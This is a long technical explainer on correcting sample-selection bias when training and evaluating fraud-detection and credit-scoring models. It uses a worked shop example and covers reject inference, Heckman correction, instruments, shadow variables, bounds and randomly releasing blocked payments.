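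Many versions of self-training assign definite labels to the cases the model is most confident about. This does change the model, but it can compound an error. Suppose the shop labels blocked payments as honest if their predicted risk is below 5% and as fraud if it is above 90%. In the first round, all the blocked payments in B and C count as honest, which halves the estimated fraud rates of both groups. The refitted logistic regression extrapolates from these lower rates and gives D a risk of 4.8% instead of 17%. Because this is below the 5% limit, the shop labels all 2,000 payments in D, its riskiest group, as honest in the second round.

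Labels from a different model can add information. The decision tree that gave D a risk of 1% or 2% would learn a risk of 17% if the logistic regression labelled the blocked payments for it. This improvement comes from the regression's assumption that risks combine additively on the logarithmic scale, which is not built into the tree. A better source of labels is a model with access to features that the final model cannot use. SentiLink, an identity-fraud prevention company, points out that legal and policy limits on a credit model's features may be looser for the model that infers the labels, so the final model does learn from the rejected applicants.

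### Hand and Henley's objection

Hand and Henley (1993), in *Can reject inference ever work?*, argued that reject inference cannot improve a model without additional assumptions or additional data. The reason is visible when one splits the risk for given features into two parts:

P(fraud | x) = P(approved | x) × P(fraud | x, approved) + P(blocked | x) × P(fraud | x, blocked)

The records give every term on the right except the last. Any value from 0% to 100% fits them equally well, so any estimate of that term must rely on something other than the records. Without assumptions, the closed filter's records are compatible with anything from 220 to 11,220 frauds among the 100,000 payments. Knowing that the filter chose at random in B and C narrows the range to between 360 and 2,360, which no treatment of the features could have done.

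Defenders of reject inference can accept this and reply that some assumptions are well founded. If a program made every decision from recorded features, an analyst has good reason to believe that approved and blocked cases with the same features carry the same risk. However, *Fighting Sampling Bias* notes that a logistic regression then needs no correction. The regression does need a suitable form, as the graded filter showed. Correction is needed more when the old filter used hidden information. Banasik and Crook (2005), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection*, report that many researchers trace the whole problem to such a missing variable. But a model trained on approved cases then gives the blocked ones the wrong labels, so reject inference based only on the model's own predictions is least reliable when it is most needed.

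A more ambitious assumption is that the data include a shadow variable, a recorded feature that helps predict the outcome but had no influence on approval once the outcome and the other features are known. Such a variable can make up for the missing outcomes even when approval depended on hidden information. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, looked for one in two credit applications and found none that was usable, because a lender uses any characteristic that helps predict default, and a characteristic the lender used cannot be a shadow variable. The shop might find one among the fields that it recorded but the old filter never received, provided the field is also unrelated to any other information the filter had.

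### A test on randomly approved loans

In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues tested reject inference on real outcomes. They could do this because the online lender Monedo had randomly approved 1,967 applications for small loans in Spain. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39% of the 39,579 applicants whom the lender accepted in the ordinary way. The researchers also had the features, but not the outcomes, of 18,047 rejected applicants.

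Their method, bias-aware self-learning, tries to avoid the compounding errors of plain self-training:

1. An outlier detector trained on accepted applicants measures how much each rejected applicant resembles them. The method drops the least similar applicants, because their labels would be unreliable, and the most similar ones, because they would add little.
2. A logistic regression trained on accepted applicants scores a random sample of those who remain.
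3. The method labels only the applicants with the lowest and highest scores, and more of them as bad than as good, because rejected applicants default more often.
4. A stronger model, gradient boosting, trains on the accepted and newly labelled applicants.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the estimated performance of the stronger model stops improving.

The researchers use logistic regression for labelling because it is less prone to overconfident predictions and, unlike decision trees, can extrapolate beyond the range of accepted applicants. They report that most of the gain came from the filtering in step 1.

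The first test of the method used a simulated lender that receives 500 batches of applicants, accepts those with a low predicted risk, observes their outcomes and retrains after each batch. The simulation also generates the outcomes of rejected applicants, so it can train an ideal model on all outcomes for comparison. The main measure was the bad rate among accepted applicants, meaning the share of defaulters among those with the lowest predicted risk. Training only on accepted applicants made this rate six percentage points higher on average than with the ideal model, and bias-aware self-learning removed about a quarter of the increase.

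The method helped when the lender accepted fewer than 20% of applicants, in a population where 30% would repay. The gains were largest when good and bad applicants were easy to tell apart and when 2% to 5% of accepted applicants defaulted. They shrank when defaults were rarer. The shop's approved payments have a fraud rate of about 0.25%, so it should expect smaller gains than a lender would.

For the real loans, the researchers trained models with each correction and tested them on the randomly approved applicants. The table shows the AUROC (the ranking measure from the electrocardiogram study) and the bad rate averaged over acceptance rates between 20% and 40%.

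| Training data or correction | AUROC | Bad rate among accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accepted applicants only | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| All rejected applicants labelled bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Labels from credit bureau scores | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Cut-off labelling | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Labelling every rejected applicant as bad did far more harm than ignoring them. If the lender accepted 20% to 40% of applicants, as it had historically, the two default rates of 39% and 66% imply that roughly 73% to 84% of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, so the rule mislabels roughly 16% to 27% of them. Cut-off labelling and parcelling barely changed the AUROC and didn't lower the bad rate.

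Bias-aware self-learning was best on every measure, but the gain is small. If the lender accepted 30% of the random sample, a difference of 1.8 points would be about ten defaults among 590 loans. The paper reports statistically significant improvements in AUROC and bad rate. However, its 100 test results for each method all come from resampling the same 1,967 applicants, so they are weak evidence of how the methods would rank at another lender.

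The filtering step also limits what the method could do for the shop. Group D payments are the least like those the closed filter approved, so an outlier detector would probably discard them before the labelling began. The shop would make somewhat better decisions about payments near the edge of what it already approves, but would learn nothing about the group with most of the fraud.

The method extends *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), by some of the same researchers, which also proposed a new measure of success called "kickout". It is based on which accepted applicants lose their place when rejected ones compete for the same number of loans, and a model scores better for dropping known defaulters. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion*, published on the site of the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, uses kickout to evaluate Confident Inlier Extrapolation.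 This method repeatedly labels the rejected applicants who most resemble the accepted ones and whose predicted outcome is most certain. An earlier version, *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (Ribeiro and Raimundo, 2025), presents this as a way to avoid blind extrapolation.

On a large real data set, Confident Inlier Extrapolation had a competitive AUROC and consistently better kickout scores than established methods. This is weaker evidence than a test on randomly approved applicants, because the kickout score is based on the known outcomes of previously approved applicants whom the new model would reject. It doesn't measure whether the previously rejected applicants who replace them would repay.

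### Evaluating a model with inferred outcomes

Inferred outcomes were more useful for evaluating models than for training them. In the simulation, a check on accepted applicants put the bad rate at about 1%, when it was really about 21%. Kozodoi and colleagues therefore propose a procedure that they call Bayesian evaluation:

1. Assemble a validation set of accepted and rejected applicants in the same proportions as among all arrivals.
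2. Take each rejected applicant's probability of default from the old scorecard.
3. Draw an outcome for each rejected applicant at random with that probability.
4. Calculate the performance measure on the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, and average the results until the average settles.

They compared the estimates with each model's actual performance on the randomly approved loans. For the AUROC, the typical error was 0.123 with accepted applicants only, 0.128 with reweighting and 0.011 with Bayesian evaluation. For the bad rate, the errors were 3.6, 3.2 and 1.3 percentage points. A doubly robust estimate, which they had to adapt to credit data, was off by 11.7 points. In the simulation, Bayesian evaluation was still more accurate than ignoring the rejected applicants even when the researchers added a lot of noise to the old scores.

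Drawing outcomes from a model's scores would also help the shop, within limits, to estimate the fraud rate if it released every payment. With the closed filter, the logistic regression's scores give about 0.70%, which is closer to the truth than the 0.25% among approved payments. With the informed filter, a flexible model's scores would only repeat the misleading 3% for group D.

The scores used in step 2 also affect which model looks best. If the probabilities come from the model under evaluation, it will appear perfectly calibrated on the blocked cases whatever their true risk. If they come from the old filter, a new model that repeats the old filter's mistakes will look better than one that corrects them. Bayesian evaluation is therefore better for predicting a model's overall performance than for deciding whether it improves on the old filter in a closed region.

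The researchers estimated the financial gain from both methods by simulating loans averaging $375 at American market interest rates. Bias-aware self-learning raised the return by up to 2.07 cents per dollar lent, and using Bayesian evaluation to choose the acceptance rate raised it by up to 5.67 cents. Assuming the lender loses half the amount owed on each default, the paper puts the gains at $2.97 and $29.27 per loan, respectively. The $29.27 is inconsistent with the maximum of 5.67 cents per dollar, which comes to only about $21 on a $375 loan. Even so, both sets of figures suggest that the lender gains more from knowing how many defaults to expect than from a slightly better model.

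### Inferred outcomes in payment fraud

*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) compared the inferred outcomes of payments with their true outcomes. It used 16,140 transactions from nine weeks of a live payment system, 813 of them fraudulent. A large language model gives each transaction a risk level from 1 to 5, and the system blocks levels 4 and 5. Every week, the system searches for rules that would release some of the level 4 transactions. In real use, the outcomes of these blocked transactions would be unknown, so the system evaluates each rule using the outcomes of similar level 3 transactions, which it had allowed.

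In the test, the researchers knew the true outcomes, so they could run the system with either inferred or true outcomes. Its recall (the share of frauds it blocked) was higher than that of a conventional model based on decision trees by 12.3 percentage points with inferred outcomes and 15.0 points with true ones. The inferred outcomes produced a slightly broader version of the same family of release rules, so the system blocked about 76 fewer transactions and missed about 22 more frauds than it did with true outcomes.

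That is a small loss, but the conditions were favourable. Level 3 is next to level 4, so the system extrapolated only a short way. All the transactions in the test had also passed the company's existing fraud checks, which is why their outcomes were known. The result shows that inference can work for cases just beyond a model's own threshold, but not that it works for payments an earlier filter had stopped.

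*Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses payments that an earlier system blocked. A language model writes the formula that rewards a blocking policy during training, and the formula treats a newer fraud model's scores as evidence about the blocked payments. Over a four-month test period, the policy's precision, weighted by payment value, averaged 3.36 points higher than that of a policy trained only on approved payments. According to the paper, the method can pass on the old system's bias if that system acted on features that the newer models do not observe, as the shop's informed filter did, and the rewards should not be treated as true labels.

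### Retraining and misleading accuracy

When a lender repeats reject inference at every update, its model's accuracy may rise while its recall, here the ability to screen out defaulters, collapses. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) found this in *The Illusion of Improvement*, where they tested several methods over successive rounds of retraining, using two types of model and three data sets, including LendingClub's loans.

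In the shop's example, a model can have higher accuracy but lower recall. A model that blocks only group D makes 1,760 errors in 100,000 payments, because it stops 1,400 honest payments and misses 360 frauds. Its accuracy is 98.2% and its recall is 62.5%. A model that releases everything makes only 960 errors, so its accuracy is 99.0%, but its recall is zero. If self-training labels more of the blocked payments as honest in each round, the model moves from blocking group D towards releasing everything, and its accuracy rises.

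Accuracy does not always rise, however. *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2025), an earlier paper on the same kind of retraining, reported a slight drop. Neither a rise nor a fall in accuracy is therefore a reliable warning, and a builder should track recall separately. Recall among approved cases leaves out the bad cases that the filter blocked, so measuring it properly requires outcomes for some of the blocked cases.

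### Unequal treatment and untested patients

Researchers disagree about whether reject inference makes lending fairer. A model trained only on accepted applicants may preserve the old filter's unreasonable judgements. But if the old filter rejected some group too often, labelling those applicants as likely defaulters can make the injustice worse. *Reject Inference*, a conference paper on this question, sets out to compare the common labelling methods on LendingClub data, and notes that little earlier work had considered fairness. Labelling all of the shop's blocked payments as fraud, for example, raises the estimated risk of a foreign card on a known device from 1% to 50.5%, so the new model would refuse every regular customer who lives abroad.

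Medicine has a similar problem when hospitals record patients without a test result as healthy. If doctors test one group less often than another, a model trained on such records will underestimate that group's risk. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, replace the assumed negative results with estimated probabilities, or pseudo-labels, and use the chance of being tested to adjust them:

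1. Train an outcome model on tested patients only.
2. Train a second model to estimate t, the probability that a patient gets tested, from the patient's features and group.
3. Let q be the test result for a tested patient, and the outcome model's current prediction for an untested one.
4. Refit the outcome model with the loss below, then repeat steps 3 and 4 until the predictions settle.

loss = L(q, m) + q × L(recorded label, m × t)

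Here L is the logarithmic loss, m is the new prediction, and the recorded label is 0 for anyone without a test. The first term keeps the prediction close to the pseudo-label. For untested patients, the second term lowers the prediction, and lowers it more if a test was more likely. In one round, if the pseudo-label is 30%, the best prediction is about 27% for an untested patient who had a 50% chance of being tested, and about 24% for one who had a 90% chance. This counteracts the tendency to give frequently tested groups higher risks. For tested patients, the loss is lowest when the prediction matches the result.

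Chang and Wiens tested the method on simulated patients and on hospital records of 5,301 people, where the task was to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. About 90% of the real patients had been tested, so they treated the recorded diagnoses as true and simulated which of them a biased doctor would have missed. In both settings, the method reduced the difference in performance between groups without making the model worse at ranking patients overall.

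The method assumes that doctors had no information about the disease that is missing from the data. Under this assumption, a model trained only on tested patients would also learn the correct risks given enough data, so the method's benefit is that it makes better use of limited samples. The method also depends on overlap, which means that every kind of patient had some chance of being tested. If a kind of patient had no chance, t is zero, the second term has no effect, and the prediction is the first model's extrapolation.

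## Correcting for information only the old filter had

With the informed filter, reweighting and doubly robust estimation both estimate a total of 420 frauds instead of 960, because neither accounts for what staff learned by telephone. Finding the old call list would be of limited help. Staff released payments in D only if the cardholder had confirmed them, so once the data include the calls, the unconfirmed payments form a closed region. The builder therefore needs either an explicit assumption about the hidden information or some feature of the old process that reveals its effect.

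### Heckman's two equations

Heckman's correction models the approval decision alongside the outcome. In the original version the outcome is a number y, such as the amount a lender loses on a loan:

- approval: the filter approves the case if a(x) + u > 0
- outcome: y = r(x) + e

The terms a(x) and r(x) are the parts that the recorded features explain. The error u is everything else that influenced approval, such as a reassuring telephone call, and e is everything else that influenced the outcome. Under the model's assumptions, u and e are jointly normal with correlation ρ and standard deviations 1 and σ, respectively. If the calls pick out safe cases, a high u tends to go with a low e, so ρ is negative.

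A case passes only if u is greater than −a(x). This has probability Φ(a(x)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Among the cases that pass, the average of u is

λ(a) = φ(a) / Φ(a)

where φ is the height of the normal curve. This quantity is called the inverse Mills ratio. Under joint normality e is on average ρσ times u, so

average of y among approved cases with features x = r(x) + ρσ × λ(a(x))

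To use the formula, the builder first fits a probit model of approval (like logistic regression, but with Φ as the curve) to both approved and blocked cases. The builder then computes λ for each approved case and adds it as a feature in a regression of y. The coefficient on λ is an estimate of ρσ. To predict y for the whole screened population, the builder uses r(x) without the λ term.

For the informed filter, λ is 0 in group A, 0.80 in B and C, and 2.06 in D. The correction grows as approval becomes rarer, because a payment that passed despite a low chance of approval probably had something in its favour that was not recorded.

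Fraud is a yes/no outcome, and adding λ to a probit model of fraud is only an approximation. Banasik and Crook recommend a two-equation probit by Meng and Schmidt (1985) for such outcomes. It counts a case as bad if r(x) + e > 0, sets σ to 1, and fits both equations at once, using

P(approved and bad | x) = Φ₂(a(x), r(x); ρ)

where Φ₂ is the cumulative distribution of two normal variables with correlation ρ.

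For group D, the shop knows that the filter approved 5% of payments and that 3% of those were fraudulent. Many combinations of ρ and the true fraud rate fit these two numbers exactly:

| Correlation ρ | Fraud rate in D that fits the records |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3% |
| −0.3 | 12% |
| −0.53 | 30% |
| −0.7 | 51% |

The third row is correct, but the records for D give no reason to prefer it. Fitting a model will still produce a single value of ρ, because the model also assumes normal errors, a particular form for r(x) and usually the same ρ for every case. That last assumption is wrong for the shop, because the filter chose at random in B and C, so the true ρ there is zero. If the builder also applied −0.53 to B and C, their estimated fraud rates would rise from 2% and 1% to about 8% and 5%.

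### A variable that changes approval but not the outcome

To estimate ρ from evidence rather than the shape of a curve, the builder needs a variable that influenced approval but is connected with fraud only through approval. Economists call this variable an instrument, and it belongs in a(x) but not in r(x).

Suppose staff had time to confirm 8% of the payments in D on quiet days but only 2% on busy days, and the payments themselves were alike. Without hidden information, the approved payments would have the same fraud rate on both kinds of day. With a true fraud rate of 30% and a correlation of −0.53, the model implies about 4% on quiet days and 1.7% on busy ones. The change in fraud rate with the approval rate therefore helps to estimate ρ. But if half of the 2,000 payments arrived on each kind of day, the shop would expect about three frauds among 80 approved payments and fewer than one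 among 20, far too few to measure the difference without pooling years of records.

Reviewer workload is a plausible candidate, and similar variables have served in other fields. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, mention the shift or day of the week on which a patient arrives at a hospital. A builder can examine workload as follows:

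1. Check that it changes approval among payments with the same features. This uses only decisions, so the shop has plenty of data.
2. Compare the features of all incoming payments on busy and quiet days. If busy days bring more foreign cards or larger amounts, the unrecorded characteristics probably differ too.
3. Compare fraud rates in a group that the filter always approves. The shop approves everything in A, so approval cannot explain a difference there between busy and quiet days.
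4. Find out why some days were busy. A fraud attack fills the review queue, and so does a holiday sale, which may attract different customers. Staff absence is a safer source of variation than the number of arrivals.
5. Ask whether hurried staff made different decisions or only fewer of them. If busy reviewers cut their calls short, the hidden information itself was worse on those days, and one ρ cannot describe both.

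A pass on the first check can be convincing evidence, but the other checks can only rule a variable out, because comparing recorded data cannot prove that workload is unrelated to the unrecorded causes of fraud.

### A test on a lender that accepted almost everyone

Banasik and Crook had rare data for testing the two-equation probit. A lender had occasionally accepted nearly every applicant, at a loss, to learn how all of them would repay, and had recorded which ones it would normally have rejected. An applicant counted as bad if the account went to debt recovery within 12 months.

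The lender's normal threshold would have accepted about two-thirds of applicants, nearly 30% of them bad. A model trained on this group predicted as well as one trained on everyone, so there was nothing to correct. The researchers therefore created stricter filters. They built an acceptance score on the 2,540 Scottish applicants, used it to rank the 9,668 from England and Wales, and divided the ranking into five equal bands. They treated only the best band as accepted, then the best two, and so on. They tested every model on the same 3,222 applicants, drawn from all five bands.

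The table gives the AUROC on those applicants. A model trained on applicants from all five bands reached 0.805.

| Share accepted | Accepted cases only | Two-equation probit | Weights | Both together |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.736 | 0.750 |
| 40% | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.708 | 0.700 |
| 60% | 0.801 | 0.801 | 0.781 | 0.783 |
| 80% | 0.804 | 0.804 | 0.803 | 0.803 |

The two-equation probit made no visible difference, and weighting made the ranking worse. In the 20% case, the 37 accepted applicants with the lowest estimated chance of acceptance had to represent 4,641 people, so each counted about 125 times. Six of the 37 (16%) were bad, compared with 39% of the applicants the constructed filter rejected.

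Combining the methods produced the worst actual decisions. With 20% accepted and each model using its own cut-off, the model trained on accepted cases alone classified 70.1% of applicants correctly, the two-equation probit 69.8%, and the combination 56.8%. Predicting that everyone would repay would have been correct for 66.6%.

Adjusting the cut-off improved accuracy more than either correction did. A plain logistic regression trained on the best fifth of applicants classified 70.2% of applicants correctly, 3.5 points below one trained on everyone. Setting its cut-off so that the number of predicted defaults matched the true number in the test group recovered 2.4 of those points. To do this, a lender needs to know how many applicants would default, but not which ones.

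The result is weak evidence about a filter like the shop's telephone calls. Banasik and Crook explain that the two-equation probit helps only when the old decisions used something that affects repayment but is missing from both equations, as when staff override a score. When a bank follows its scoring rule exactly, the approval equation has no error left to correlate with the error in the repayment equation. Their constructed filter was a score computed from recorded variables, and the estimated correlations, between −0.01 and −0.10, were all statistically indistinguishable from zero. The experiment is good evidence that Heckman's method doesn't help when a formula made the decisions. Nobody has tested it as cleanly on decisions that depended on a reviewer's private knowledge, because that would require outcomes for the people the reviewer refused.

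### Reviewers who differ in strictness

If several people made the old decisions, some of them probably approved cases that others would have refused. The contraction method, introduced in *The Selective Labels Problem*, uses these differences to compare a model with human decision-makers, even when the humans had information that the data doesn't record. It doesn't require normally distributed errors or an estimate of ρ.

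Suppose the shop sends 1,000 comparable payments to each of two reviewers. The lenient one approves 900, including 40 frauds. The strict one approves 800, including 30 frauds. The method then works like this:

1. Take the 900 payments that the lenient reviewer approved, all of which have known outcomes.
2. Score them with the new model and remove the 100 with the highest risk. This leaves 800 of the original 1,000, the strict reviewer's approval rate.
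3. Count the frauds that remain. If 25 of the 40 were among the payments removed, 15 remain, half as many as the strict reviewer let through.

The comparison uses only observed outcomes. But the simulated policy also keeps the lenient reviewer's 100 refusals, so it shows how the model performs on payments that reviewer has already screened. If the shop dismisses the reviewer, the model loses whatever information the reviewer gathered by telephone. The method also can't evaluate a policy that approves more than 90% of payments, or assess the model on a kind of payment that even the lenient reviewer always refused.

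The comparison also fails if the two reviewers saw different kinds of cases. Fraud teams often give difficult payments to their most experienced staff, who may look strict only because their cases are worse. The builder can compare the recorded features of each reviewer's queue, within the same shift and product line if necessary, but queues with matching features can still differ in hidden risk. Assigning payments to reviewers at random balances the hidden risk too, and a team that still uses human reviewers can easily start doing so.

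When the judge on duty hears whichever cases arrive, cases are assigned to judges almost at random. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues relied partly on this in their bail study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained an algorithm on New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, using only information that judges had at the hearing. In one policy simulation, following the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no increase in jailing, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

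Contraction alone cannot establish those headline figures. An algorithm that jails the same number of people but chooses them differently must release some whom judges jailed, and no one knows how they would have behaved. The study therefore also varied its assumption about how much more often detained defendants would have failed to appear in court than released ones. The evidence is stronger for an algorithm that adds detentions to a lenient judge's decisions than for one that replaces the judge.

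A related approach extrapolates from real reviewers to an imaginary one who approves everything. Suppose reviewers who approve 50%, 70% and 90% of comparable payments let through 2, 8 and 14 frauds per 1,000 payments reviewed. Extending a straight line through these points gives 17 frauds per 1,000 at 100% approval. But even the most lenient reviewer refused the last 100 payments, and if all of them were frauds, the total would be 114. The approach works best when some reviewer already approves nearly everything, because the extrapolation is then short.

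### Shadow variables and the German bank

The shadow variable is the opposite of an instrument, because it helps predict the outcome but had no influence of its own on approval. It can be used only if the shop recorded it for blocked payments too.

Suppose the shop's records show whether the customer's email address was less than a week old, which the staff making the calls never saw. In group D, 60% of frauds and 10% of honest payments have a new address. If the calls were unrelated to the age of the address except through fraud, those percentages also hold among approved payments, where the shop can measure them. Among all 2,000 payments in D, approved and blocked, 25% have a new address. Writing f for the fraud rate in D, the shop can then solve

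25% = f × 60% + (1 − f) × 10%

which gives f = 30%, the true rate, although only 3% of the approved payments were fraudulent.

In practice, the 60% would have to be estimated from three approved frauds. If one, two or all three of them had a new address, the estimate of f would be 64%, 26% or 17%. The estimate is also unreliable, even in large samples, when having a new address is only weakly related to fraud. If 12% of frauds and 10% of honest payments had a new address, an error of half a percentage point in the share among all arrivals would move the estimated fraud rate by 25 points.

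Bücker re-examined a German bank's 9,780 credit applications. The bank had accepted 4,000 of them, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. An earlier analysis, which Bücker co-wrote, had used the number of months at the current address as the shadow variable, because it had the least influence on acceptance of the 13 recorded characteristics. Nobody had checked whether it predicted default, and Bücker found that the relation was weak. The variable contributed 0.33 to a chi-squared statistic for which Bücker wanted at least 10, and an unrelated variable would exceed 0.33 more than half the time.

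The original analysis nevertheless produced a correction that looked statistically significant. It estimated that the odds of acceptance were 939 times higher for an applicant who would repay than for one with the same characteristics who would default. Bücker's recalculated 95% range runs from 1.6 to about 630,000, which covers everything from a barely selective bank to a nearly infallible one. The 99% range extends down to zero, so it includes a bank that preferred defaulters. Bücker does not claim exact coverage for these ranges, but the shape of the likelihood shows how little the data restrict the answer. The weights implied by the estimate also left an effective sample size of only 154.

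No other characteristic would have been suitable. Four had no detectable influence on acceptance, but they were far too weakly related to default. Only the credit bureau score passed the threshold of 10 for that relation, and it was among the three characteristics with the most influence on acceptance. This fits Bücker's point that lenders build their scores from whatever helps predict default. In simulations, a characteristic became usable once the lender's score missed its effect completely, but missing only part of the effect did not make it more suitable.

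A score that adds up straight-line effects cannot capture a relation that changes direction, so a builder might look for one. For example, if both very small and very large payments are risky but the old score assumed that risk rises steadily with the amount, the builder could try the distance from a typical amount. For the informed filter, the builder would still have to know that the telephone staff ignored this distance.

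### Bounds on the missing outcomes

If no instrument or shadow variable is convincing, the builder can report every fraud rate that is compatible with the records. Rambachan and colleagues start from the difference in risk between blocked and approved cases with the same features:

δ(x) = P(bad | x, blocked) − P(bad | x, approved)

The records never show δ(x), which was Hand and Henley's objection to reject inference, but the builder can state limits for it.

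With no limit for D, the closed filter's total lies between 360 and 2,360 frauds, as calculated earlier. The informed filter puts three of D's frauds and 97 of its honest payments on record, which narrows the range only slightly, to between 363 and 2,263. More payments of the same kind would not narrow the range further, because its width comes from the blocked cases and not from chance.

A limit on the strength of the hidden information does narrow them. One option is to assume that the risk of blocked cases is at most some multiple of the risk of approved cases with the same features. Parcelling applied one such multiple as if it were known. Here the builder states a range and carries it through to the answer. For the informed filter, with the random choice in B and C taken as given, the results are:

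| Risk of blocked payments in D, relative to approved ones | Fraud rate in D | Total frauds |
|---|---:|---:|
| The same | 3% | 420 |
| 1 to 5 times as high | 3% to 14% | 420 to 648 |
| 1 to 15 times as high | 3% to 43% | 420 to 1,218 |
| No limit | 0.2% to 95% | 363 to 2,263 |

The true multiple is about 10.5, so the range in the second row excludes the true value. The bounds are only as reliable as the limit, which has to come from knowledge of how the old filter worked.

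It often helps to ask how strong the hidden information would have to be to change a decision. The fraud rate in D can reach the shop's blocking threshold of 20% only if blocked payments are about seven times as risky as approved ones. Staff who know that every approved payment had a cardholder's confirmation will probably find this quite possible. Rambachan and colleagues call the point at which the decision changes the "breakdown level". They studied personal loans at a large Australian bank, where a credit score appeared more accurate for applicants with high incomes than for those with low incomes, and calculated how strong the hidden information would have to be for that gap to disappear.

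A shop can also use bounds to make a decision without knowing the exact fraud rate. Suppose a blocked honest payment counts as a loss of one unit and a missed fraud as four, matching the shop's threshold. With the limit of 15, the average loss from releasing a payment in D is at most 4 × 43%, or about 1.7 units, while the average loss from blocking it is at most 0.97 units. A shop that wants to keep its worst possible average loss low would therefore block D. With the limit of 5, the worst average loss from releasing falls to about 0.6 units, and the shop would release D instead.

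Differences between reviewers tighten the bounds further, without Heckman's assumption that errors are normally distributed. Suppose one reviewer saw a random share of the payments in D and approved 60% of them, and 15% of the approved payments were fraudulent. Then at least 9% of the payments in D are fraudulent. The rate is at most 9% + 40% = 49%, which it would reach if every payment this reviewer blocked was fraudulent. The builder calculates such a range for each reviewer and keeps the part that all the ranges share. A reviewer who approved only 5% does little to narrow the result, because that reviewer's range is 95 percentage points wide.

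Some organisations have a substitute outcome for blocked cases, such as a later default on a different loan. Rambachan and colleagues derive bounds by assuming that the substitute agrees with the true outcome as often among blocked cases as among approved ones. This assumption is risky when the earlier filter worked well. Suppose card issuers' later reports of stolen cards identify half of the frauds in D and never flag an honest payment. The reports would agree with the true outcome for 98.5% of approved payments, because so few of those are frauds, but for only about 84% of blocked ones. Assuming 98.5% agreement for both groups would give a fraud rate among blocked payments of between 14% and 17%, when the true rate is 31%.

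Allowing for even a modest amount of hidden information can leave the signs of many of a model's coefficients uncertain. Bücker examined nine statistically significant coefficients in a repayment model for the German bank's 5,908 applications from existing customers. He allowed applicants who would repay to be up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as defaulters with the same characteristics. Five of the nine coefficients then kept a definite sign. When he also allowed for sampling error, only the coefficient for the lowest credit bureau class did. The shop's telephone calls were far more selective, since an honest payment in D was about 14 times as likely to pass as a fraudulent one.

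A closed region has no approved cases, so there is no approved risk to multiply, and Rambachan and colleagues exclude such regions by assumption. The builder can still state limits on the fraud rate directly. Under the closed filter, it seems safe to assume that a foreign card does not make a payment from a new device less risky, so D should have a fraud rate of at least 2%, the rate in B. If the fraud team is also sure that no more than half of the payments in D are frauds, the total lies between 400 and 1,360. That range is less than half as wide as the original, but the shop still can't tell whether to block D when its fraud rate could be anywhere between 2% and 50%.

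## Letting some blocked cases through to learn their outcomes

Under the closed filter, the bounds show only that the fraud rate in group D is between 2% and 50%. If the shop releases a random 5% of D, it learns 100 outcomes, about 30 of them frauds, and then has the same kind of records as under the graded filter.

### The procedure and its price

Manapat, in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk from 2018, describes how the payments company Stripe does this. Applied to the shop, the procedure is:

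1. Score the payment and note whether the filter would approve or block it.
2. If the filter would approve it, let it through and record a probability of 1.
3. If the filter would block it, look up the release probability, for example 5%. Draw a random number between 0 and 1, and release the payment if the number is below 0.05.
4. Store the features, the score, the filter's decision, the release probability and the final decision.
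5. Wait for the outcome. Manapat's example allows 60 days for cardholders to dispute a payment.
6. In training and testing, weight each payment that went through by one over its recorded probability.

The last step is ordinary reweighting with exact probabilities, and it also works with the informed filter. Suppose the telephone calls continue and the shop releases a random 5% of the 1,900 payments in D that staff still block. About 30 of these 95 payments will be fraudulent. Each released payment counts 20 times and each of the 100 confirmed payments counts once, so the estimate for D is on average 597 + 3 = 600 frauds, the true number. The shop needs no record of the calls, because the random draw does not depend on what staff heard. It must record which payments the draw released so that it can weight them correctly. If it pooled all 195 payments with equal weights, it would estimate a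 fraud rate of 17%, below its blocking threshold of 20%.

Releasing blocked payments costs money through fraud, but it also recovers some honest sales that the shop would have lost. A missed fraud costs the shop four units and a blocked honest payment costs one, so releasing a payment with fraud risk p on average costs 4p and saves 1 − p, a net cost of 5p − 1. In D, the net cost is half a unit per payment.

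| Share of D released | Payments | Frauds let through | Net cost in units | Standard error of D's fraud rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 20 | 6 | 10 | 10.2 points |
| 5% | 100 | 30 | 50 | 4.6 points |
| 20% | 400 | 120 | 200 | 2.3 points |

Halving the error requires releasing four times as many payments. A new model that wrongly released all of D would cost the shop 1,000 units per 100,000 payments screened, so spending 50 units to avoid this mistake is worthwhile.

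### Stripe's release curve

Manapat gives an example with invented figures. A system scores a million payments and blocks those scoring above 50, except for a random 5% that it releases.

| Score | Payments | Outcomes known | Honest | Fraudulent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 890,000 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

Of the 5,000 released payments, 4,000 are fraudulent, so the estimated precision is 0.80. Each released payment represents 20 payments above the threshold, which gives an estimated 80,000 frauds there. Adding the 10,000 frauds below the threshold makes 90,000, so the estimated recall is 80,000 / 90,000, or 0.89. Without the release, the company would know only that it had missed 10,000 frauds, so it could not calculate either measure.

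Manapat prefers a release probability that falls as the score rises, although a uniform 5% is simpler. The system would release many payments scoring just above 50, fewer at 60 and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at 100. He reasons that a risk team may allow a fixed monthly loss for such tests, say $10,000, and that this money is best spent where the model is least certain. The shop's cost formula supports this approach, since the net cost of a release is zero at a fraud risk of 20%, exactly on the threshold, and 3.75 units at 95%.

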